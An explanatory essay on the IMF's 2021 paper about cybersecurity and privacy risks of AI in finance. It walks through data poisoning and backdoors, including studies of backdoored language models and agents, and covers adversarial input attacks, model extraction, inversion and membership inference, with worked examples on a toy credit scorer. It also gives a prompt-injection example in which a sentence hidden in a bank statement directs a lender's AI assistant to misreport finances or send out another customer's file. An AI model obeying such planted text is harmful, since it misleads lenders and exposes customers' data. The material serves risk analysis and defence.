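# El Bachir Boukherouaa on the cybersecurity and data-privacy risks of AI in finance

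## The 2021 IMF paper and the risks it lists

Banks and other financial firms use artificial intelligence to decide who gets a loan, flag card payments that look fraudulent and search for laundered money. The systems learn from records of past customers, which makes them useful but also opens them to attack. Someone who can alter those records, or the applications and queries that reach a model, may be able to change its decisions or extract the data it learned from. Boukherouaa, Shabsigh and colleagues (2021) described these dangers for financial regulators in *Powering the Digital Economy*, along with the technology's benefits and other risks, such as bias and decisions that nobody can explain.

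El Bachir Boukherouaa and Ghiath Shabsigh prepared the paper with six collaborators: Rangachary Ravikumar, Aquiles Farias, Khaled AlAjmi, Alin T. Mirestean, Jose Deodoro and Ebru S. Iskender. The Monetary and Capital Markets and Information Technology departments of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) issued it in October 2021 in a series for staff research. According to its disclaimer, the views are the authors' own and do not necessarily represent those of the IMF, its Executive Board or its management. Adrian (2021) repeated the paper's account of data poisoning, input attacks and leaks of personal data in *AI and Regtech*, a speech he gave on 29 October as director of the Monetary and Capital Markets Department. The AI Summit New York's speaker page, *EL Bachir Boukherouaa*, listed his post in December 2023 as chief of the Data and Economics Division in the IMF's IT department.

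In August 2023 the two lead authors published a follow-up on generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Shabsigh and Boukherouaa, 2023) examines which of the 2021 risks these models aggravate and which new ones they bring. The note carries the same kind of disclaimer.

### Why financial AI needs so much personal data

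In the 2021 paper, Boukherouaa and colleagues use "AI/ML" for artificial intelligence and machine learning together, because current systems rely mostly on machine learning. By 2021 the financial sector was adopting them fast. In a World Economic Forum survey they cite, 77 percent of responding institutions expected AI to be of high or very high importance to their business within two years. Banks had moved more slowly than investment managers, partly because bank data are confidential.

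AI systems for credit scoring, fraud detection and money-laundering checks tend to perform better with more records about more people, kept in a form that a model can use. A traditional lender looks at an applicant's borrowing history. An AI/ML system can add social, business, location and internet data, and can use bill payments, social media activity and search engine use to score someone who has never borrowed. One common fraud detection method groups ordinary transactions into clusters and flags whatever falls outside them, so the system has to hold a great deal of information about customers who have done nothing wrong. Most money-laundering alerts are false alarms, and firms use data on customer behaviour to weed them out. Because these systems need so much personal data, Boukherouaa and colleagues treat data privacy and cybersecurity as conditions for using AI in banking and investment.

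### How a model learns and answers

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference text from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes between the training and deployment stages of predictive models. In training, an algorithm receives past examples with the correct answers and adjusts the model to minimize its errors. In deployment, the model makes predictions about new cases. People outside the firm may then have query access, which means they can submit cases and see the model's answers.

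A small invented credit scorer makes this concrete. It uses three features of an applicant, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1: the debt ratio, the record of missed payments and the age of the applicant's account. From these it computes a score,

z = 2(debt ratio) + 3(missed payments) − 1(account age) − 1.5

and turns the score into a probability of default,

p = 1/(1 + e^−z).

The lender refuses the loan when z is above 0, which means p is above one half. A real lender would refuse at a much lower probability of default, but this cut-off keeps the arithmetic simple. An applicant with a debt ratio of 0.5, missed payments of 0.2 and an account age of 0.6 scores 1.0 + 0.6 − 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.5. The probability of default is about 38 percent, so the lender approves the loan. A second applicant, with values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 in the same order, scores 1.2 + 1.5 − 0.2 − 1.5 = 1.0. The probability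 is about 73 percent, so the lender refuses.

The formula is a logistic regression, one of the standard predictive models that Vassilev and colleagues name. The training algorithm finds the numbers 2, 3, −1 and −1.5 from past loans by making a total penalty as small as possible. The penalty is −ln(p) for a loan that defaulted and −ln(1 − p) for a loan that the borrower repaid. Suppose the second applicant above, whom the model gives a 73 percent chance of default, were a past customer in the training data. If the file records a default, the penalty is only 0.31. If it records repayment, the penalty is 1.31, which pushes the weights toward values that make similar people look safer. The model learns about borrowers only from this file, so false records affect the weights just as true ones do.

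After training, the weights stay fixed until the lender retrains the model. Each new application is a query to the model, which returns a decision. Some users see only "accept" or "refuse"; others, such as a business partner connected through a programming interface, may also see the probability. A person who can query the model but cannot see its weights has black-box access.

Each AI-specific threat in the 2021 paper targets one of these points. Data poisoning alters the examples used to set the weights. An input attack alters an application without changing the weights. Model extraction, model inversion and membership inference use the model's answers to try to recover, respectively, the model itself, features of its training data, or whether a particular person's record was in that data. Backdoors are harder to place because the attacker usually has to alter the training data to plant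 a trigger and then alter a later input to set it off.

How much an attacker knows about the system also matters. An attacker may have only black-box access, full knowledge, or something in between, such as knowing which features a model uses but not how it weighs them. Vassilev and colleagues single out finance, healthcare and cybersecurity as fields where this last case is important, because firms there often convert raw records into chosen features before training. Borrowers, for example, can guess without hacking that missed payments count against them.

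### The risk profile

Boukherouaa and colleagues list the risks in an annex table, which gives each risk's source, its category and the form it would take. The annex has eighteen rows under five sources: data, algorithm, cybersecurity, technology management and systemic risk. Six of the rows concern security or privacy. The table below condenses their wording and adds a last column showing the stage of a model's life at which each risk applies.

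| Source of risk | Category | How the risk appears | Where it strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Traditional cyber threats | Human or software failures | Any point |
| Cybersecurity | Data poisoning | Training goes wrong | Training |
| Cybersecurity | Input manipulation | A working system makes wrong decisions | Deployment |
| Cybersecurity | Model extraction or inversion | An attacker recovers training data or the model | Queries |
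| Data | Privacy | Data leaks damage public trust | Stored data |
| Algorithm | Privacy | The model's own operation leaks data by accident | Outputs |

Privacy appears twice because a firm can expose personal data in two ways. The loan file itself may leak, or, even if the file stays secure, the outputs of a model trained on it may reveal some of the data. A bank that deletes its training file after use has dealt with the first risk but possibly not the second, since Boukherouaa and colleagues warn that a model may "remember" individuals after the data are gone.

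The rows overlap more than the table suggests. The table lists model inversion under cybersecurity, but the attack takes personal data, and Vassilev and colleagues class it with extraction and membership inference as a compromise of privacy. The annex seems to divide the risks by intent, with deliberate theft under cybersecurity and accidental leakage under privacy. The distinction would matter little to a customer whose record is exposed, but it might matter to a bank, because its security staff and its privacy lawyers are usually different people. Traditional threats also overlap with the new ones. Comiter (2019) pointed out in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* that a trained model is a file on a computer. An intruder who gets into that computer by ordinary means can copy the file or replace it with a poisoned one.

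The remaining rows matter here mainly because they connect to these six. Under "algorithm", the annex lists models that fail when the economy shifts and decisions nobody can explain. Both make it harder to tell an attacked model from one that is merely performing badly. Under "technology management", it lists exposure to outside suppliers. Its systemic rows cover the concentration of those suppliers, the growing similarity of credit decisions across firms, how quickly one wrong assessment could spread, and providers outside regulators' reach. The annex assigns no likelihood or cost to any row, so a supervisor could use it as a checklist but not to rank data poisoning against, say, bias.

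### From a corrupted model to the financial system

Boukherouaa and colleagues argue briefly that corrupted AI systems could weaken the financial sector's ability to assess, price and manage risk, that systemic risk could then build up unobserved, and that trust in the sector would suffer. This claim goes beyond an attack on one lender's credit-scoring model, which would ordinarily be a problem for that lender alone. Some steps in the argument are much better supported than others, so they need to be considered separately.

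An attack that alters the scorer can make the lender misprice loans. Suppose it moves the scorer's constant from −1.5 to −2.5. The first applicant's score falls from −0.5 to −1.5, and the estimated probability of default falls from 38 to 18 percent. On a loan of 1,000 with nothing recovered after default, the lender now expects to lose about 182 when the true expected loss is about 378, so it sets its interest rate and reserves too low. The second applicant, whom the lender should refuse, now scores 0 and gets the loan.

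For the risk to build up unobserved, the error must also escape notice. *Powering the Digital Economy* argues that a poisoned model may be undetectable as long as its malicious behaviour does not disturb routine diagnostic tests. That is plausible for a backdoor, which does nothing until its trigger arrives. It is less plausible for the shifted constant described above, because a lender that expects 18 defaults in a hundred such loans and sees 38 will eventually investigate. There is some tension in the argument, because corruption tends to stay hidden only when it affects few loans, and an error broad enough to matter to the whole system tends to show up in the loan book. The worrying cases lie in between, for instance long loans on which defaults take years to appear.

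The error then has to reach many firms. The paper's cybersecurity passage does not explain how it would, but its pages on financial stability suggest a way. If many lenders buy their models from a few providers, or train them on the same data, one fault could affect them all. The paper warns that such providers could become single points of failure. It also says that lending already tends to amplify the economic cycle, because falling default rates encourage more lending, and that AI/ML may speed this up while making it harder to see. None of this requires an attacker, and the paper's best example did not involve one. During the COVID-19 pandemic, aggregate credit scores in the United States improved despite record job losses because the algorithms did not capture the temporary relief measures that were supporting borrowers. The episode shows that many models can err in the same direction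 at the same time, but it is not evidence that an attacker could cause this on purpose.

In the 2021 paper, Boukherouaa and his co-authors discuss trust only briefly. They treat public confidence as essential to finance and infer that manipulated systems and leaked records would erode it. Shabsigh and Boukherouaa are more specific in their 2023 note, where they suggest that false content from generative AI could cause panic and, in the worst case, bank runs.

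### The sources behind the warnings

The passages on cybersecurity and data privacy fill about a page and a half of a paper of some thirty pages. They report no experiment and no incident at a financial firm. For the central idea, that attackers manipulate data to exploit "inherent limitations" of the algorithms, the paper relies on a policy report by Comiter from Harvard's Belfer Center. Comiter argues that programmers can't patch these weaknesses as they would ordinary software bugs, because the models learn from data alone and pick up patterns that are easy to disrupt. That reasoning would also apply to a credit model. But the report's cases are mostly altered images and road signs, and finance is not among the five areas Comiter considered most exposed: content filters, the military, law enforcement, human tasks passing to AI, and civil society.

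On hidden backdoors, the paper cites *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), which tested a defence against three backdoor attacks. The defence cut the success rate of the attack on traffic-sign recognition from 99 to 29 percent. This is good evidence that backdoors work in a laboratory. It also shows that defenders who look for backdoors can weaken them, which the 2021 paper leaves out.

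The paper's claims about threats to privacy have the least support. It gives no source for its description of model extraction, inversion and membership inference, or for its statements that AI/ML can unmask anonymised data, remember individuals or leak their details. On security, Shabsigh and Boukherouaa warn in the follow-up that generative models could be vulnerable to poisoning and input attacks, but the work they cite is their own 2021 paper. That paper acknowledges in its conclusion that users, developers and regulators did not yet understand the full extent of the technology's strengths and weaknesses.

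## How data poisoning and input attacks make a financial model decide wrongly

Data poisoning and input attacks can both get a bad loan approved, but they require different kinds of access, and a lender is more likely to notice one than the other.

### From altered records to a changed rule

Boukherouaa and colleagues describe data poisoning as adding special samples to the training data so that the system learns to classify wrongly. In the credit scorer this comes down to arithmetic. During training, each past loan pushes on each weight in proportion to

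(p − y) × (value of the feature),

where p is the estimated probability of default, and y is 1 for a loan that defaulted and 0 for one that the borrower repaid. A positive result pushes the weight down, a negative one pushes it up, and training settles where the pushes cancel out.

Suppose the loan file holds 100 borrowers just like the applicant whom the scorer gave a 73 percent chance of default, and 73 of them defaulted. An attacker adds 50 invented borrowers with the same features, all marked as repaid. Now 73 loans in 150 defaulted, or just under 49 percent. A scorer trained only on these records would put the applicant's chance of default below one half and approve the loan. In a full loan file, other borrowers' records affect the same weights and limit how far the fakes can shift them. The attacker would need more fakes, which would also change the scores of applicants the attacker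 has no interest in.

An attacker who only wants to do damage can use a cruder method, marking loans in the training data as repaid or defaulted at random. This makes the scorer worse at telling good borrowers from bad ones. A lender can catch this by testing the model on past loans whose outcomes it trusts, because accuracy falls for all kinds of borrowers.

### Why ordinary tests can miss a backdoor

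A backdoor is more selective. If the scorer also uses the stated purpose of the loan, the attacker can add fake borrowers who all look risky, want to buy beekeeping equipment and repaid their loans. The scorer then learns a weight for beekeeping, say −3. The applicant with a score of 1.0 now scores −2.0 when asking for a beekeeping loan, and the estimated probability of default drops from 73 to 12 percent. Scores for other kinds of loans are unaffected by this weight because their beekeeping feature is 0.

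If the lender tests this model on clean past loans, none of which mention bees, the test won't reveal the planted weight. Testing on loans set aside from the poisoned file won't reveal it either, because some of those loans carry both the trigger and a false "repaid" label, and the model's predictions match those labels. An analyst might spot the odd weight by reading the formula of a scorer this small, but a neural network with millions of weights can't be read that way.

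The example also suggests why a backdoor may need few records. Loans with a 0 for beekeeping don't change the beekeeping weight, however many the file holds. Honest records can offset false ones about ordinary borrowers, but they do little to correct what the model learns about a trigger that never appears in them.

### Who can reach the training data

According to Boukherouaa and colleagues, poisoning requires "privileged access to model and training information". That is reasonable for a model trained on a bank's own loan file, which the bank's defences protect, but it doesn't hold for models trained on public web data.

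Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, assumed a low-skilled attacker with little money and no inside knowledge. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and whoever trains a model downloads the pictures later. Some of the addresses belong to domains that have since expired, so an attacker can buy those domains and serve different pictures. For $60, Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01 percent of either of two popular datasets, a share that had often been enough to poison a model in earlier experiments. For $1,000, they could have controlled at least 0.02 to 0.79 percent of the images in each of ten datasets. They also found a way to poison datasets built from Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but Wikipedia copies its articles for download in a predictable order,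 so an attacker can time an edit to appear just before the article is copied.

Outsiders can influence a bank's private loan records because customers supply some of the data. A fraud ring could take out small loans that share some unusual detail and repay them all. The records would be accurate, but a model trained on them could wrongly learn that the detail signals a safe borrower. The ring would need patience and enough money to repay the loans, but no access to the bank's computers. This is an inference from how the models learn, and the studies discussed here don't test it on a lender. Still, it suggests that an attacker may not need "privileged access" to poison some private data.

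### How few documents are enough

If an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, poisoning gets harder as training sets grow. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers need a fixed percentage in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

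The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a finished model to a task. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

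These results have clear limits. Gibberish is easy to measure but only a nuisance, whereas a bank would worry about a model that quietly gives a wrong answer. The team did not test whether backdoors planted in the initial training survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. According to Anthropic's own summary of the work, attackers' main difficulty is getting their documents into the training data, not writing enough of them.

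A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor survives later training on clean data. They poisoned only the initial training data of three smaller models, then used clean data to turn each into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor survived in the 4-billion-parameter model. When the trigger was ordinary-looking text, the agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of test prompts, compared with 10.5 percent when the trigger was a rare string. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard tests (58.5 against 58.3 percent at the largest size), which supports the 2021 warning that diagnostics can miss such a model.

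The high success rate came from poisoning 0.1 percent of the training data, about 100 million tokens (word fragments), which is far more text than 250 documents contain. The attack on the largest model still sometimes worked at 0.0005 percent, roughly the amount of text that Souly and colleagues used. Neither experiment involved a credit model, and poisoning 250 web pages isn't equivalent to poisoning 250 loan records. The findings matter most to banks that build assistants on language models from outside suppliers, because those banks can't see or clean the original training data.

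### From the panda to the loan applicant

To illustrate input attacks, Boukherouaa and colleagues reproduce a well-known picture of a panda. Someone adds noise too faint for a person to see, and an image recognition system confidently labels the result a gibbon. The picture comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who made the noise with a short formula:

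x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, θ stands for the model's weights, y is the correct answer and J is the penalty for a wrong answer, which training reduces by changing the weights. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows, for each number in the input, whether raising it would increase or decrease the penalty. The attacker uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every number by the same small step ε in the direction that increases the penalty. For the panda, ε was 0.007, about the smallest difference that an ordinary digital image can record.

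A step this small works because an image contains so many numbers. In a model that adds up weighted inputs, the output moves by the step size ε multiplied by the average size of a weight and the number of inputs. With 100,000 inputs and an average weight of 0.01, a step of 0.007 moves the output by 7. In the credit scorer, whose three weights have sizes 2, 3 and 1, the same step moves the score by only 0.042.

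For a logistic regression like the scorer, the formula gives the most damaging change for a given ε. Take an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.6, missed payments of 0.2 and an account age of 0.2. The score is 1.2 + 0.6 − 0.2 − 1.5 = 0.1, so the lender refuses. If this applicant would in fact default, applying the formula means lowering the debt ratio and missed payments and raising the account age. With ε at 0.05, the result depends on which of these the applicant can change.

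| Features moved by 0.05 | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | Refuse |
| Debt ratio, missed payments and account age | −0.2 | Approve |
| Debt ratio and account age | −0.05 | Approve |
| Account age only | 0.05 | Refuse |

A loan applicant can't alter every input to a credit model the way someone editing an image can alter every pixel. Missed payments, for example, are recorded in a credit bureau's files, which the applicant can't edit. The applicant can lower the debt ratio by overstating income, and perhaps raise the account age by claiming an older account at another bank. If the lender checks income against payslips, the applicant can falsify only the account age, and a step of 0.05 is no longer enough. An applicant might also lower the debt ratio by paying off a card, but then the lower score reflects a real improvement.

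Attack methods built for images can ignore the limits on what a real record can contain. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) reports that one such method, applied to records of network traffic, produced values as high as 247,739 in the fields marking a record's category, which should add up to 1. A version with constraints kept the records valid. *CaFA* (2025) notes that an attack on tabular data may break the database's own rules, which would make it impossible to carry out. A high success rate on financial data therefore means little without knowing which features the researchers allowed the attack to change.

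### Attacks on credit and fraud models

In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of model on nearly 400,000 loans from Lending Club, an American platform that matched borrowers with investors. The attacker knew the model's weights, but the formula-based attacks could change only four figures: income, debt-to-income ratio, revolving credit balance and the share of available credit in use. Their step was a tenth of each figure's range.

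Under the panda formula, the share of defaulting loans that the logistic regression caught fell from 76 to 65 percent. An attack that looks for the nearest point where the decision flips, with no fixed cap on the change, did more harm, cutting the share from 76 to 51 percent for a transformer, the most complex of the three models. Niewzwaag and colleagues also measured how often a model ranks a random good loan as safer than a random bad one. For the logistic regression, this fell from 0.904 to 0.862, so the model still separated borrowers fairly well. In a preliminary test that let the attack alter any feature, the figure was 0.78.

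Even the restricted attack may assume more freedom than a real attacker would have. Lenders can often check credit balances against a credit file, and changing a feature by a tenth of its range can require a very large misstatement. Incomes in the raw data, for example, ran up to 8.7 million dollars.

The card fraud results look more dramatic but are harder to interpret. In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used 284,807 European card transactions from 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. With full access to a logistic regression model, they cut the share of frauds it detected from 92 to 56 percent. Of the 36 altered frauds, 34 also got past a random forest, a different kind of model whose workings the attack did not use. An attacker could therefore, in principle, practise on a substitute model. But such transfer is easier when both models have learned from the same data, as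 these had.

The attack also moved 28 abstract features by about 2.2 each. The data's publisher had computed these from the real transaction details to protect confidentiality. A thief can choose the shop, time and amount of a purchase but can't set the abstract features directly, and Fok and colleagues did not show what purchase would produce the altered values.

Card thieves, unlike loan applicants, don't have to alter an existing record. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) points out that they can choose a transaction's features from scratch. It also notes that labelled fraud data are hard for attackers to obtain, which makes it difficult to build a good substitute model.

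Some attacks need neither the model's weights nor a substitute model. In *Boundary on the Table*, Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who sees only the decision. Their method changes a record until the decision flips, repeatedly halves the gap to find the boundary, and then undoes as much of the change as it can. Against the scorer, the refused applicant above could try debt ratios of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.55, all approved, and then 0.575, which is refused. After four tries, the applicant would know roughly how much to understate the ratio. Kazoom and colleagues report success rates above 90 percent across many models. Their rules kept values valid, but a valid income may still be false. A lender that receives four applications from one person in an afternoon also has good reason to check them.

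None of these studies documents an attack of either kind on a model in use at a financial firm. They use public datasets and models that the researchers trained themselves. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues also knew of no real poisoning of a web-scale dataset. The lack of known attacks is only weak evidence of safety, since a good backdoor leaves few signs and a bank that found one would have little reason to publicise it. However, people have long lied on loan applications, and some of these lies probably exploit a model's weak points even though the applicants use no formula to find them.

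### Defences and what they cost

Carlini and colleagues proposed protecting web data from poisoning by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each item, so that anyone who downloads it later can detect a change. Six of the ten datasets adopted the idea. The check also rejects harmless changes, such as a resized picture, which shrinks the usable data. For Wikipedia, they suggested copying articles in random order, or waiting long enough for editors to remove vandalism, which makes the data slightly stale. A fingerprint can't detect a record that was false from the start, as with the invented borrowers.

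Remedies are less certain once a backdoor is inside a model. The pruning defence cited in the 2021 paper greatly weakened one image backdoor but did not remove it. Further training on clean data helped somewhat in experiments by Souly and colleagues, but it left the backdoors planted by Hu and colleagues largely intact.

The standard defence against input attacks is adversarial training, in which the developer adds attacked examples with their correct answers to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut one image model's error rate on attacked digits from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. On the Lending Club data, a logistic regression trained against the fast gradient sign method ranked attacked loans better than unaltered ones, at 0.947 against 0.898. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the model had partly learned to recognise the fixed step that the method adds. A fraudster who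 used a different step might escape detection. The training gave no protection against another attack, which pushed some values at random to their extremes.

They found little loss of accuracy on unaltered applications, but their detailed results show that the neural network missed more defaults. Training it on the panda formula raised its overall accuracy on those applications from 81.5 to 84.8 percent but lowered the share of defaulting loans it detected from 77 to 68 percent. Most loans in the data were repaid, so a model can gain accuracy by approving more people. Training on a mixture of attacks gave more even protection, though the network still detected only 72 percent of defaults.

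A lender may benefit more from checking the inputs than from changing the model. In the scorer, verifying income was enough without changing the weights. Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend plausibility checks and verification against outside sources alongside adversarial training. These checks slow decisions and add paperwork, which would probably burden applicants with irregular incomes or thin credit files most, the people AI lending is supposed to help.

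### Search results and prompts as routes of attack

In their 2023 note, Shabsigh and Boukherouaa extended both threats to generative AI. The note warns that people could use search engine optimisation, the techniques websites already use to rank higher in search results, to plant content in the data that generative models learn from. A company might, for instance, publish many flattering web pages about its own bonds in the hope that a bank's AI research assistant will repeat what they say.

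Boukherouaa and his co-author added that this risk "may not be material" for the time being, because models were then trained on and operated with internet data from before 2021. They expected that to change quickly. But the reasoning was weak even in August 2023. Six months earlier, Carlini and colleagues had shown that an old dataset can be easier to poison than a new one, because more of its web domains have expired and anyone who buys them can change the content they serve. A cut-off date also doesn't protect against material planted before it. The note's appendix mentions that developers were building applications to let models search the web, which would expose them to new pages without retraining. The remark offers no reassurance now that language models routinely browse and use tools.

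Shabsigh and Boukherouaa thought that systems built for a single firm could be particularly vulnerable, because attackers can target a narrower set of data. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning results slightly complicate this argument. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, a small dataset is not much easier to poison than a large one, and the risk again depends on who can add data to it.

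The note also covers prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts malicious instructions into the text that a model reads. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is processing as one stream of text, and it can mistake one for the other. An applicant might hide a sentence in a bank statement telling the lender's AI assistant to describe the finances as sound. Like an input attack, this does not change the model's weights, but it requires no gradients or knowledge of the model, only a plausible sentence. Verifying the applicant's income would still help with the loan decision, but the bank also has to limit what the assistant can open and send, because a hidden sentence could instead tell it to send another customer's file to an outside address.

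## How models and personal data are exposed

A lender's model can leak information even if it decides every application correctly. Boukherouaa and colleagues group model extraction and model inversion together as attempts to recover the training data "or the model itself", and call membership inference a variant. But the three attacks have different aims and need different access, and a defence against one may not protect against another.

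| Attack | What the attacker wants | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | The model's decision rule | Many queries, ideally answered with probabilities | The weights, or a model that gives similar answers |
| Model inversion | Features of the people in the training data | Answers to queries or, better, the weights | Usually a typical profile of a group |
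| Membership inference | Whether one person's record was in the training data | That record, query access and often similar data | A guess, with some chance of error |

### Recovering the credit scorer in four queries

Suppose a loan broker can submit any values to the credit scorer through a programming interface and see the probability of default. The scorer turns a weighted sum z into a probability p, and the broker can reverse that step with z = ln(p/(1 − p)). Each answer then gives one linear equation in the scorer's four unknown numbers, a constant and three weights, so four suitable queries are enough to recover them.

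| Debt ratio, missed payments, account age | Probability | ln(p/(1 − p)) | What the broker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.182 | −1.5 | The constant is −1.5 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.622 | 0.5 | The debt ratio's weight is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.818 | 1.5 | The weight of missed payments is 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.076 | −2.5 | The account age's weight is −2.5 + 1.5 = −1 |

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed that d + 1 random inputs are almost always enough to copy a logistic regression with d features, so the inputs need not be zeros and ones. They also copied a decision tree, which sorts applicants through a series of questions and so has no equations to solve. They treated each confidence value as a marker for one path through the tree and varied the inputs to see when the path changed. On the commercial service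 BigML, they trained a tree on German credit records and then copied it in about ten minutes with 1,150 queries. BigML's minimum charge for that many queries was under $6.

A fraudster who has a copy of the model can practise input attacks offline, where the lender sees no suspicious applications. The fraudster also avoids the owner's fee for each query, and the copy can make it easier to attack the training data.

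Lenders often have to explain their refusals, and Boukherouaa and colleagues noted that better explanations might help outsiders manipulate a model. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined whether explanations also help outsiders copy a model. They studied two outputs of explanation software, a ranking of the features that mattered most and cut-off values that divide each feature into ranges. Across six datasets, the rankings gave no consistent advantage. The cut-offs made copies agree with the original up to 41 percentage points more often, but they were quartiles of background data, which an attacker with similar data can calculate. An attack that used no explanations did better on numerical features than the earlier attack that relied on them. Withholding these cut-offs would therefore give a lender little protection, at least against someone who has similar data, sees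 probabilities and knows the type of model.

### Copying larger models

Exact recovery is much harder for large language models. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered only the last layer of some OpenAI models. At each step, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, about 100,000 for GPT-4, but it computes these scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers. However many prompts an attacker sends, the scores can vary in only as many independent ways as that list has entries. The attacker can count those ways to find the length of the list, and can use the same scores to recover the last layer, up to a mathematical transformation that the attacker can't determine.

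This cost less than $20 for each of two small models, and the team estimated that it would cost under $2,000 for the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo. The team could not recover the other layers. Older methods of exact recovery rely on making tiny changes to numerical inputs and measuring how the output changes, which doesn't work when the input is words. They also require simpler networks with far fewer weights, and more precise outputs than commercial services give. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the team warned them.

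An attacker who only wants similar answers doesn't need to copy a model's weights. *From Models to Services* (2026) distinguishes exact extraction from functional imitation, in which the attacker trains a cheaper model on the target's outputs. Developers call this distillation and routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In September, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), and put the total at billions of tokens since late 2024. The following month, Anthropic reported early evidence that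 new defences had cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026).

These campaigns targeted AI developers, not banks. Imitating a leading language model took millions of exchanges, while copying the German credit decision tree took about a thousand queries. A query limit low enough to stop someone from distilling a language model could therefore still let them copy a lender's credit model.

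### What inversion recovers

Model inversion recovers information about the training data, though usually not whole records. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes inversion, which recovers aggregate details of a class, from training data extraction, which recovers individual examples.

To invert the credit scorer, an attacker could search for the applicant profile with the highest predicted risk of default. That profile has the highest possible debt ratio and number of missed payments, and a brand-new account. The attacker learns that past defaulters tended to have these traits, which most bankers could guess without the model. Inversion is more intrusive when a class consists of one person. Boukherouaa and colleagues mention that some financial firms use facial and signature recognition to verify customers. In such a system,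 the typical example an attacker recovers for a class might resemble one customer's face.

Extraction can make inversion easier, because many inversion attacks work better with a model's weights than with its answers alone. Extraction sometimes exposes personal data directly. Tramèr and colleagues found that some models include training records in their parameters, so anyone who copies such a model gets information about the people in those records.

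### Finding out who was in the training data

Membership inference works because models usually fit their training records better than new ones, as training adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty on those records. Someone who already has a borrower's details, including whether the loan was repaid, can submit them, calculate the penalty and treat a low one as a sign that the record was in the training data. The credit scorer would give only a faint signal, because no single loan among thousands can change its four numbers much. A neural network with millions of weights can fit individual borrowers more closely.

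A low penalty may also mean only that the case is easy, such as a borrower with almost no debt who repaid. When the 2021 team tried the simple penalty test on an image model, the test was right 60 percent of the time overall, but only 48 percent of the time on the 1 percent of images it ranked most likely to be members. Their improved attack trains some comparison models with a given record and others without it, then checks which group's penalties are closer to the target model's. At low false-alarm rates, it found about ten times as many members as earlier methods.

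Overall accuracy is misleading for another reason, which is that members are usually rare among the people an attacker might check. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, use a formula that takes this into account:

chance that a flagged person is a member = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of candidates who are members, T is the share of members the test flags, and F is the share of non-members it flags. Suppose there are 100,000 candidates, of whom 1,000 are members. A loose test with T at 60 percent and F at 40 percent flags 600 members and 39,600 non-members, so only 1.5 percent of the people it flags are members. A strict test with T at 5 percent and F at 0.1 percent flags 50 members and 99 non-members, so about 34 percent of the people it flags are members. On an even mix of members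 and non-members, however, the loose test is more accurate, classifying 60 percent of people correctly, compared with about 52 percent for the strict test.

Recent results on credit data fall between these two cases. *TabPATE* (2026) covers models that read a set of labelled records along with each query instead of learning weights from them. On German credit records, an attack that wrongly flagged 1 percent of non-members found 4.7 percent of members, or 1.7 percent if it saw only the model's decision. If 1 percent of candidates were members, about one in 22 of the people flagged by the better attack would be a member. But when the attacker could add 20 mislabelled copies of a person's record to the set, the share of members found rose to 99.8 percent. Restricting who can add records therefore protects privacy as well as accuracy.

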